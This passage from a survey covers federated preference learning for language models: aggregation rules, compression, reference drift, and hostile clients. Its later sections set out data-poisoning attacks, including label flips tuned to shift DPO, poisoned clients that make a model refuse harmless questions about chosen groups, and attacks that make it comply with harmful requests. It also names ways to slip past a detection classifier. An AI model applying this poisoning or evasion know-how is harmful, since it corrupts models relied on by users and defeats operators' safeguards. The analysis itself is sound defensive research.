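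On groups left out of training, PluralLLM's predictions scored about 4% better than those of a centrally trained network, with nearly equal fairness between groups. The claim that it converges 46% faster needs correcting because it compares PluralLLM's 634 rounds with the central network's 1,180 passes through the data, and each round contained six local passes.

The finished network can act as a reward model for each group. The server's language model answers survey questions, and every group scores the answers locally and sends back only the scores. A thousand scores take 4 kilobytes, so bandwidth is no longer a problem, but the server still has to combine the groups' scores into one reward.

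Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared four rules for this: the average, the minimum, the maximum, and an adaptive rule that favours groups with low scores in the past. If $s_g$ is the past score of group $g$, between 0 and 1, and $r_g$ its current score, the adaptive rule for $N$ groups is

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-s_g)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-s_j)/0.1}}, \qquad r=\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

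A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's has an $\alpha$ 2.7 times as large. Because the values of $\alpha_g$ add up to one, the exponents are small and $r$ is close to $\frac1N\sum_g\alpha_g r_g$, which is a weighted average divided by the constant $N$.

The server uses this rule only when the groups' scores differ enough. It measures how even the scores are with a fairness index, $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. In the 2025 comparison, the server switched to a plain average once the index reached 0.9, which still allows a standard deviation of a third of the mean. For two of the measures of agreement, the index was already above 0.9 before this training began. For these, the adaptive rule and the plain average gave matching results, as one would expect if the adaptive weights were never used.

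The results differed when the model had to rank survey answers. The table shows how closely the model's rankings agreed with the groups', on a scale from 0 to 1, when training used the same measure as the reward.

| Rule | Average over groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Plain averaging did slightly better than the adaptive rule for the worst-served group. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule did best for that group, with 0.61, but that number is the rule's average over all groups.

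Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99 to keep the adaptive weights active for most of training. They tested three small language models on an international survey and an American one. They report that worst-group alignment improved by 28% over averaging in the best case. When the models predicted how people in each country would answer, APPA had the highest average and worst-group scores for all three. On the American survey, the minimum rule sometimes did better. It gave the smallest model an average score of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for APPA.

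All these scores measure agreement with PluralLLM's predictions, not with new answers from people. If PluralLLM predicts a group's preferences incorrectly, the language model learns the mistake and still scores well for that group.

Missing scores could also distort APPA's weights. APPA updates each group's past score by adding 80% of its old value to 20% of the latest score. If a server recorded a lost report as zero, a group's past score would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, and its $\alpha$ would rise almost fivefold relative to a group that stayed at 0.8. These figures follow from the formula, as the experiments had no lost reports.

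### Ten clients who disagree

The handling of messages can decide whose preferences count. In an invented example, ten clients each send a value for the same parameter. Negative values make the model's answers shorter, and positive values make them more detailed. Seven clients send −0.1 and three send +0.5.

The mean is +0.08, so the answers get more detailed. The median and a majority vote on the signs both move the parameter the other way. The other outcomes in the table come from dividing the remaining sum by the number of messages that arrive.

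The last column shows a similar disagreement over a whole training run. Ten clients judge one pair of responses, and seven choose the brief one. The model's only parameter is the Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two responses. If the model gives the brief response a probability of $p$, each of the seven clients contributes a gradient of size $1-p$ toward it, and each of the other three contributes a gradient of size $p$ away from it. With averaging, training settles where $7(1-p)=3p$, so $p=0.7$.

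| Handling of the messages | Change in one round | Final probability of the brief response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.08 | 70% |
| Sign vote | One step down | Approaches 100% |
| Median | −0.1 | Approaches 100% |
| Clipping each value at 0.1 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Loss of two of the three minority messages | −0.025 | 87.5% |
| Dropping values smaller than 0.5 | +0.15 | About 50% |

Averaging the updates reproduces the clients' 70–30 split. With the sign vote or the median, the majority's preference determines the result. Clipping has nearly the same effect, because it shortens the large updates that the minority sends once the model has moved away from the minority's preference. Dropping small values favors the minority. As soon as the model leans toward the majority, the seven majority clients' updates become too small to send, and the other three clients' updates move the model back.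 Error feedback should bring the result back to about 70%, because the small values would eventually be sent.

None of these results is simply wrong. Voting takes into account only how many people are on each side, while averaging also takes into account how far the model is from what each person wants. But an engineer may choose between voting and averaging unintentionally, by setting a clipping limit for stability or picking a compressor to save bandwidth.

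This arithmetic has only one parameter, while a preference in a real model depends on many. None of the preference-learning experiments by Wu, Srewa, Jiang, Huang and their colleagues varied the compression or the loss rate and then checked whose preferences the model had learned. The effect in a real model is therefore an inference from this arithmetic and from the experiments with unevenly divided images. Jiang and colleagues propose a benchmark that would help to measure it by reporting each client's win rate, the result for the worst-served client, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, and the amount of data each client sent.

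### Fewer messages in theory and in tests

The closest measurements come from Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, who analysed federated DPO when only some clients take part. With $S$ clients per round, $H$ local steps, $T$ rounds and learning rate $\eta$, the average squared gradient norm is at most

$$\frac{2(F(x^{(0)})-F^*)}{\eta HT}+\frac{8L\eta\sigma^2}{S}+16L^2\eta^2HG^2+\frac{16L^2\eta^2H^2\sigma^2}{S}$$

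Here $F$ is the average DPO loss over all clients and $F^*$ is its minimum, $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, $\sigma^2$ is the noise from sampling data, and $G^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ because of their preferences. Both $L$ and $\sigma^2$ grow in proportion to response length, so training on long responses needs smaller steps. The proof covers models whose scores are linear in fixed features, not neural networks.

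Jiang also states that no algorithm can, in general, avoid an error of order $HG^2/S$. This lower bound is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, whose terms all go to zero in a long run with a suitably small learning rate.

In the experiments, five clients with 120 preference pairs each trained DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. After 80 rounds, the remaining gap to a stationary point was about 0.56 with one client per round, 0.29 with three and 0.10 with all five. If the error were proportional to $1/S$, it would have been 0.19 with three clients and 0.11 with five. Outdated models also slowed training. The gradient norm fell to about 0.30 when clients always started from the current model, but only to about 0.70 when their copy could be two rounds old.

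These numbers measure whether training has converged, but not whose preferences the model reflects. In the example with ten clients, the gradient of the average loss is zero at 70%, although three of the clients wanted the other response. The bound also assumes that the server picks clients at random, so it doesn't account for bias from unequal delivery. Jiang leaves compression and Byzantine clients to future work.

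*Federated Linear Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how reducing communication worsens performance. A dueling bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks two options, such as two chatbot responses, observes which one a user prefers, and tries to choose good options while it learns. If the best available option has score $r^*$ and the chosen ones have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the regret for that comparison is $2r^*-r_1-r_2$.

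Many users, called agents, jointly estimate the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In the accurate version, the agents and the server exchange gradients after every comparison until the estimate is optimal. The version that communicates less allows only one exchange, which adds a term to the regret bound that grows as $N^{3/2}\sqrt{dT}$ for $N$ agents, $d$ features and $T$ comparisons per agent. One assumption behind that term can't hold as written, because it requires a matrix built from a single comparison to have full rank. The intended matrix may be an average over many comparisons.

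In simulations with 50 to 150 agents, the version with fewer exchanges had higher regret than the accurate one, but both did much better than agents learning alone. The simulation computed the accurate version's estimate directly, so it doesn't show how many exchanges that version would need. In both versions, agents also send a $d \times d$ matrix after each comparison, which is 25 numbers for the simulation's five features but 16.8 million for 4,096.

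All agents in this work share the same true scores, so sparse communication makes the common estimate worse for everyone without favoring some agents' preferences over others'.

### Low-rank adapters as compression

Most of these methods save bandwidth with low-rank adapters (LoRA). For each frozen weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the client learns a change of the form $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. It then sends $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a 768 × 768 matrix with $r = 8$, the client sends 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

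For rank-16 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues' estimate of 168 million numbers conflicts with another figure in the same paper, a 2,000-fold reduction, which would leave only about 3.5 million. The size is easy to calculate for LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers:

| Matrices in each layer | Size | Adapter numbers per layer at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in the attention part | 4,096 × 4,096 | 524,288 |
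| 3 in the feed-forward part | 4,096 × 11,008 | 724,992 |
| Total | | 1,249,280 |

Over 32 layers, this comes to 40 million numbers, or 160 MB at 32 bits each. The model has 6.74 billion parameters, so the reduction is about 170-fold. Adapters totaling 168 million numbers would need a rank of about 67. Even adapters on only two attention matrices per layer need 8.4 million numbers, while a 2,000-fold reduction would leave about 3.4 million.

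Unlike top-k, adapters leave nothing over for error feedback to recover, because the client only ever looks for changes of rank $r$.

Averaging adapters also introduces an error. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, and one client has $A=B=1$ while another has $A=B=-1$. For both clients, the product $AB$ changes the weight by +1. If the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately, it gets zero for both, and the change disappears. Clients that start each round from the same adapter rarely end up this far apart, but the product of the averages differs from the average of the products when the clients' adapters differ.

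Nobody has established how high an adapter's rank must be for preference learning. Jiang and colleagues point out that DPO has to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which may take more directions than a low-rank adapter has. If many groups share one adapter, the most common preferences might take up most of its capacity. This is a guess, and testing it would require separate results for each group.

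*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) uses adapters to keep clients' preferences separate. Each client keeps a private adapter on its device and sends an update of the entire base model, so the method saves no bandwidth. Because the adapter can learn preferences specific to its client, the updates to the shared model conflict less. A lost message would also leave the client's adapter intact.

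They tested this on five clients with 120 preference pairs each. The gradient norm was lower than with ordinary federated DPO, while loss and accuracy were similar. The clients' accuracy rose from 30–60% to 75–85%, but it was measured on the training pairs, so some of the gain may be memorisation. Rank 4 gave the highest accuracy, about 82%, and rank 16 the lowest, only a few points lower.

### Clients with different reference models

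Unlike the loss in ordinary federated training, the DPO loss depends on a reference model as well as the model being trained. Clients with different reference models therefore optimise different implicit rewards, even if they have the same current model and data. Jiang and colleagues call this problem reference drift.

A single lost message can make two clients weight the same preference differently. Suppose the server occasionally replaces the reference with the current model, and one client misses the replacement. Since the old reference, training has raised the log-probability of a preferred response by 14 relative to the rejected one, which is only 0.14 per token over a 100-token response. With $\beta=0.1$, the client with the old reference calculates $h=1.4$ and multiplies its gradient by $\sigma(-1.4)$, or about 0.2. A client with the new reference calculates $h=0$ and multiplies its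 gradient by 0.5. The client that missed the message therefore gives the preference only 40% as much weight as the other client does.

Jiang and colleagues propose sending all clients a new reference model at fixed intervals, which they call a synchronized reference update. The clients' references stay identical only if every client receives each update. The updates also weaken the constraint that keeps the trained model close to the original, because each new reference includes all the changes made so far and DPO then penalises only further changes.

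Their example of the danger of reference drift is faulty. They say that when two clients with opposite preferences have references that lean in opposite directions, their gradients cancel and training stalls, and that a shared reference would prevent this. But if the current model is neutral and equals the shared reference, both clients multiply their gradients by 0.5 and the gradients still cancel, so the stall comes from the conflict between the preferences.

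The supporting experiment is tiny, with five clients that shared 120 preference pairs and trained 4,096 adapter parameters for 50 rounds. Jiang and colleagues report that the whole model has 16 million parameters, although the dimensions they list add up to only 4 or 5 million. The table gives the final DPO loss.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Central training on all data | 0.42 |
| No server, each client's reference frozen at the start | 0.55 |
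| Server, new reference every 4 rounds | 0.62 |
| Server, references not synchronised | 0.68–0.70 |
| No server, reference reset to the neighbours' average every 4 rounds | 0.68–0.70 |

These losses are hard to compare. A model that equals its reference always has a loss of 0.693, so every reset pushes the loss back toward that value, however much the model has learned. This alone could explain the last row. The row above it is the main evidence for reference drift, but Jiang and colleagues don't explain how the clients' references came to differ. If every client had kept the starting model as its reference, there would have been no drift.

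The best distributed result came from frozen references. If all clients start from the same model, their frozen references are identical, and a lost message can't make them differ later. Jiang used a frozen reference in the experiments with DistilGPT-2. FedBis and FedBiscuit avoid mismatched references because only the server runs DPO, and it needs only one reference.

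## Hostile clients in federated alignment

A client can corrupt preference learning without tampering with its update. It only has to swap the preferred and rejected responses in some of its users' choices, then train as the protocol requires.

### What one reversed label does

The DPO gradient for one pair is $-\sigma(-h)\nabla h$, where $h$ is the implicit reward gap. Reversing the label swaps the two responses, which turns $h$ into $-h$ and the gradient into $\sigma(h)\nabla h$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

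$$\sigma(h)\nabla h+\sigma(-h)\nabla h=\nabla h$$

because $\sigma(h)+\sigma(-h)=1$. One reversed label therefore shifts the gradient by exactly the gradient of the gap.

Once the model has learned a preference well, an honest label changes it little, but a reversed label pushes it away from that preference at almost full strength. At an implicit reward margin of $h=2$, the DPO gradient is scaled by 0.12 for an honest label and 0.88 for a reversed one. Jiang and colleagues print the gradient with $\sigma(h)$ instead of $\sigma(-h)$, which would give the most weight to pairs the model already gets right, but their description of the factor in words matches $\sigma(-h)$.

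Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, applied this identity to log-linear policies. In such a policy, the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features $\psi(x,y)$, apart from a normalising term that cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so

$$h=\beta\big(\theta\cdot(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l))-c\big), \qquad \nabla h=\beta\big(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big)$$

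where $\theta$ holds the model's parameters and $c$ depends only on the reference model. The parameters don't appear in $\nabla h$. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts, and the effects simply add up. In a neural network the shift is still $\nabla h$, but $\nabla h$ changes as the model trains, so a calculation made at the start becomes less accurate.

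The same identity limits what label flips can do. Yang and colleagues assume features of length at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. For training to end at a chosen target model, the flips must cancel the clean gradient $g$ at that model, which takes at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ flips. If $\beta=0.1$ and the gradient summed over all pairs has length 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. This limit applies to an attacker who can only change labels. A hostile client can send any update, and only norm clipping or a robust aggregation rule on the server limits its effect.

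### Random and targeted flips

Randomly reversing fewer than half of the preference labels weakens the preference a model learns but doesn't reverse it. Suppose 80% of users prefer response A to response B, and somebody reverses a fifth of the labels at random. The model then learns a 68% preference for A, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the reward gap falls from $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ to $\log(0.68/0.32)=0.75$. A trainer who knows the flip rate can recover the original share by calculating (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.8. The model also learns 68% if two of ten equally weighted clients reverse all their labels and the server averages the updates.

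Targeted flips do more harm because the attacker can concentrate them on one topic. If 5% of all labels are flipped at random, the 80% in the example becomes 77%. If the same number of flips all fall on one topic that makes up 5% of the data, the model learns 20% instead of 80% on that topic, and its other preferences don't change. This assumes the model can learn the topic separately from everything else, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

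Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, measured the effect on real language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They reversed 5% of the labels in two public preference datasets, using an existing attack that favours long responses, then trained the models with DPO. The models' outputs became 25 to 163% longer on average.

An attacker can often flip fewer labels. When a dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features, many different sets of labels lead to the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest flips. In experiments, this reduced the number of flips by 8 to 30%. The attack stayed about as strong as before on the dataset with 74,000 pairs, but it weakened on the one with 161,000 pairs, where the reduction was largest. There, the smallest model's outputs grew by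 27% instead of 55%, and the largest model's by 127% instead of 163%. The method didn't reduce the number of flips on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features.

Yang and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful set of flips is computationally hard in general, but a simple search was enough in small cases. It took about a seventh of a millisecond to recover all seven flips they had planted among 50 real preference pairs. The resulting model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target. But they had derived the target from the planted flips, so a solution was certain to exist. The experiment doesn't establish how often an attacker could reach a target chosen independently.

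The identity is also useful for defence, because the size of a flip's effect, $\beta\|\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\|$, is the same whether or not the label is reversed. A trainer can therefore calculate it without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) removes or down-weights the pairs with the largest possible effect. The test used 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels reversed, and compared the resulting model with one trained on clean data using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

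When the attack reversed the highest-impact pairs, trimming (removing the pairs with the highest impact) cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. That was the easiest possible case, because the defence discards the same pairs the attacker reversed. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, the defence combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty alone left a divergence of 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it only to 0.118. The trainer also has to guess an upper limit for the number of reversed pairs, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low. If the attack is small, losing clean data can do more harm than the attack.

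All three studies are centralised, with one party holding all the pairs. In a federation, an attacker sees only its own pairs, which makes precise targeting harder. But the server sees no pairs, so it can't trim them, and a hostile client would not trim its own.

### Clients that teach the model to refuse

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) showed that a few clients can make a shared model refuse harmless questions about a topic of their choice. Its federated experiments used instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, rather than preference learning. Ten clients with 500 examples each trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B over 30 rounds, and the server averaged the adapters. The honest clients trained on general instructions and a little safety data, while the hostile ones trained on examples of refusals on the target topic.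 In a stronger version of the attack, the hostile clients also changed their loss function to give those examples more weight.

| Hostile clients | Defence | Refusals, data changed | Refusals, data and loss changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | None | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| 2 of 10 | None | 95% | 98% |
| 2 of 10 | Multi-Krum | 92% | 96% |
| 2 of 10 | FreqFed | 94% | 97% |
| 2 of 10 | MESAS | 93% | 96% |
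| 2 of 10 | AlignIns | 91% | 94% |

The first row averages over four targets (men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers). The defence tests used only the Democratic Party. FreqFed compares the low-frequency components of the updates, MESAS applies several statistical tests, and AlignIns checks the direction of each update. None of these defences made much difference.

Ordinary tests would hardly have revealed the attack. With two hostile clients, the model's helpfulness score stayed between 4.14 and 4.25, compared with 4.23 without an attack, and its safety score fell from 95 to between 85 and 92.5. The model refused 2 to 13% of questions on other topics.

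Here, a single client in ten made the shared model refuse most questions on a topic, although Jiang and colleagues argue that distributed training degrades gradually under attack because a hostile client influences only its own contribution. This probably happened because the honest clients had few examples about the topic, so their updates did not counteract the hostile client's. In the example with responses A and B, the honest clients had judged the same pair, and their labels outweighed the false ones.

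The defences failed because the hostile updates were not outliers. Al Mamun and colleagues found that they lay closer to the previous shared model than the honest updates did. Their explanation is that a safety-trained model already knows how to refuse, so it needs only a small change to refuse more often. To raise the probability of a refusal from $p$ to $\alpha$, the model's output distribution must move by a KL divergence of at least

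$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

Raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 90% requires a change of 3.8 on this scale, compared with at least 12.1 for raising a new answer from one in a million to 90%. The formula measures how far the answers move, not the parameters, so it makes the small updates plausible but doesn't prove that they must be small.

A centralised experiment in the same paper shows how such refusals could affect people. The researchers poisoned 1% of an adapter's training data, then trained the adapter further as a medical chatbot. The chatbot refused 23% of the questions from patients who had given their ethnicity as South Asian, and hardly any of the same questions from other patients.

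### Filtering clients by their adapter updates

A server may do better if it knows what a hostile update looks like. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on labelled examples of honest and hostile updates. It looks at the change in one part of the adapter in the model's first layer, scaled to length 1, and estimates the probability that the client is hostile. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. The method comes in three versions:

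- **Step-level** classifies the adapter after every local training step and keeps a running count for each client.
- **Client-level** classifies only the final update of each round and averages the results over rounds.
- **Shadow-level** has each client train a second adapter, which serves only for the check and never enters the shared model. If the classifier flags a share $\rho$ of the local steps, the client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$. A client with 10% of its steps flagged keeps 48% of its weight, and one with half of them flagged keeps less than 1%.

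This experiment also used instruction tuning. There were ten clients, and three took part in each of the 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on ordinary chat logs, and the hostile ones trained on harmful requests with compliant answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on one combination of datasets. Safety is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model classified as safe, and utility is a score for general helpfulness.

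| Hostile clients | Safety, plain average | Safety, shadow-level | Utility, plain average | Utility, shadow-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | – | 2.72 | – |
| 20% | 20.8 | 77.3 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| 30% | 14.8 | 77.1 | 3.18 | 3.20 |
| 40% | 7.3 | 75.0 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 75.4 | 3.34 | 3.06 |

The attack raised the utility score, so training would have appeared to be going well if the server monitored only helpfulness. With plain averaging, Qwen2.5-7B scored 96.2 for safety without hostile clients, 66.9 with 20% hostile clients and 24.4 with 50%. With 30% hostile clients, the shadow-level filter raised safety from 44.2 to 96.9, and utility was 5.17 compared with 5.15. The filter did less well on Llama when the honest clients used a different set of chat logs. In that setting, safety reached only 37 to 42 with half the clients hostile, compared with 53 to 54 without an attack.

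Robust rules did much worse on Llama. With 30% hostile clients, the safety score was 20.6 with Multi-Krum and 11.4 with the trimmed mean. But the experiment put these rules at a disadvantage. When a server draws three of ten clients at random and three of the ten are hostile, most of the drawn clients are hostile in 18% of rounds. With five hostile clients, this happens in half of the rounds. Rules that rely on an honest majority can't work in those rounds, but a classifier trained in advance doesn't need a majority.

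The classifier's advantage depends on attackers not trying to avoid it. The step-level and client-level versions stop updating the clients' weights after 20 rounds, because the classifier gets less accurate as the shared model changes. A client that trains honestly for 20 rounds would therefore keep its weight for the other 80, whatever it sends. The shadow-level version keeps checking, but the client trains the shadow adapter itself, so a hostile client could train that adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data. Tao and colleagues tested neither strategy.

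The classifier also has to be trained on the type of attack it is meant to detect. In the experiments, its training examples came from the same data sources as the attacks, although not from the same samples. Al Mamun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a comparable classifier for adapters, in a centralised setting. It caught every adapter with a more conventional attack but classified all ten of their poisoned adapters as harmless, even after they had added refusal attacks on other topics to its training data. A filter of this kind might therefore miss induced refusals in a federation too.

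The step-level filter wrongly flagged 5 to 18% of honest updates, the client-level filter 3 to 17%, and the shadow-level filter at most 0.6%. The shadow-level filter needs a second adapter, which raised graphics memory use from 21 to 41 GB. All clients must also start from the same initial adapter, and each new base model needs its own classifier. The clients sent their adapters without further compression. Heavy quantization or top-k would change the direction of the updates, which the classifier relies on, so a server that used either would probably have to train the classifier on compressed examples.

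### When clients exchange text

Some decentralised systems exchange text instead of updates. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies systems in which each participant's model answers mathematics or programming questions, the participants share the answers, and each one trains its own model on the answers that earn a reward. The messages are tiny, but they open another route for attack. The reward depends on the final result, and training reinforces every word of a successful answer, including anything an attacker has added. With one hostile participant in four, the honest models learned to insert a meaningless phrase in almost 100% of their answers within 40 training iterations. Other attacks taught them that 2 + 2 = 5, made them load an attacker's code library in more than half of their programs, or more than doubled the length of their answers. One defence rejects text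 that the recipient's own model would be unlikely to write. It stopped the inserted phrase and the code library, but not the false arithmetic or the long answers. A second defence uses a judge model to read every answer. It stopped the same two attacks and eventually the false arithmetic, but not the long answers, and it accepted only 75% of correct, honest solutions. A program can check the answers to these tasks, but it cannot check preferences, so a judge model would have to decide whose taste is acceptable.

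### Telling dissent from attack

The server in a preference-learning federation has the same difficulty. Suppose ten clients compare responses A and B. In seven of them, 80% of the labels favour A, and in the other three only 20% do. The three may serve a community that sincerely prefers B, or their users may agree with everyone else and an attacker may have reversed all their labels. The updates are identical in both cases, so the server can't tell which is true, just as with the 13 clients that sent zeros and ones.

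But the right result depends on whether the three clients are sincere. If they are, the model should learn the equal average of all ten clients, which is 62% for A. If they are hostile, it should learn 80%. Removing them with a filter is right if they are hostile but silences a community if they are sincere. Jiang and colleagues call this an open problem. Neither Al Mamun and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues included honest clients with opposing values, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a filter would remove sincere dissenters.

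Since the updates can't settle the matter, the server needs other information. It could compare all clients with a few that it trusts, much as FLTrust compares them with an update from the server's own clean data. This works only if the trusted clients include every community with distinct values. If they all belong to the seven, the server will reject the other three, sincere or not. If the server also trusts one of the three, it knows that the preference for B is genuine, but an attacker can now imitate that client. With two impostors and one sincere dissenter, the model would still end up at 62%, although the eight honest clients alone would give 72.5%. Trusted clients can prove that a preference exists, but to find out how many people hold it, the server would have to verify who is behind each client.

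Another approach is to test each update on prompts where every community agrees on the right answer, such as requests for help with building a bomb. This should catch attacks like those in the Safe-FedLLM experiments, which made the model comply with harmful requests. It would probably miss attacks that induce refusals, since models attacked this way still did well on safety tests. To catch those, the server could also ask the same harmless question about several political parties or ethnic groups and compare the refusal rates, which is how Al Mamun and colleagues measured the damage. But someone has to think of the right groups in advance, and a community may want some refusals, as when a school prefers a model that stays out of party politics. Such tests can enforce what everyone agrees on, but they would never include A and B. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from testing clients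 one by one.

Robust rules instead rely on a limit to how far honest clients may differ, and their remaining error grows with that limit. In the example, when the model has learned 80% for A, the seven clients' gradient with respect to the reward gap is zero, while the other three have a gradient of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a limit below 0.6, the server treats sincere dissenters as faulty, but with a limit above 0.6, attackers can send exactly what those dissenters would have sent. Choosing the limit therefore means deciding how much disagreement the system will accept. The limit also doesn't stop induced refusals, because those updates differed less from the shared model than honest ones did.

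Clustering avoids part of the problem by giving each group of similar clients its own model. The seven clients would get a model that favours A, and the other three would get one that favours B. If the three were attackers, they would mainly harm themselves. This assumes that clients can't easily join a group where they don't belong. Small groups are also easier to take over. If two attackers joined three sincere clients and pushed towards A, the group's model would move from 20% to 44%. A group of attackers might also get a model that helps with dangerous requests, so the operator would still need the tests on agreed prompts. Any part of the model that all groups share remains open to attack. If the server then merges the groups' judgements into one model, as FedBiscuit does by majority vote, it must again decide how much weight to give the three clients.
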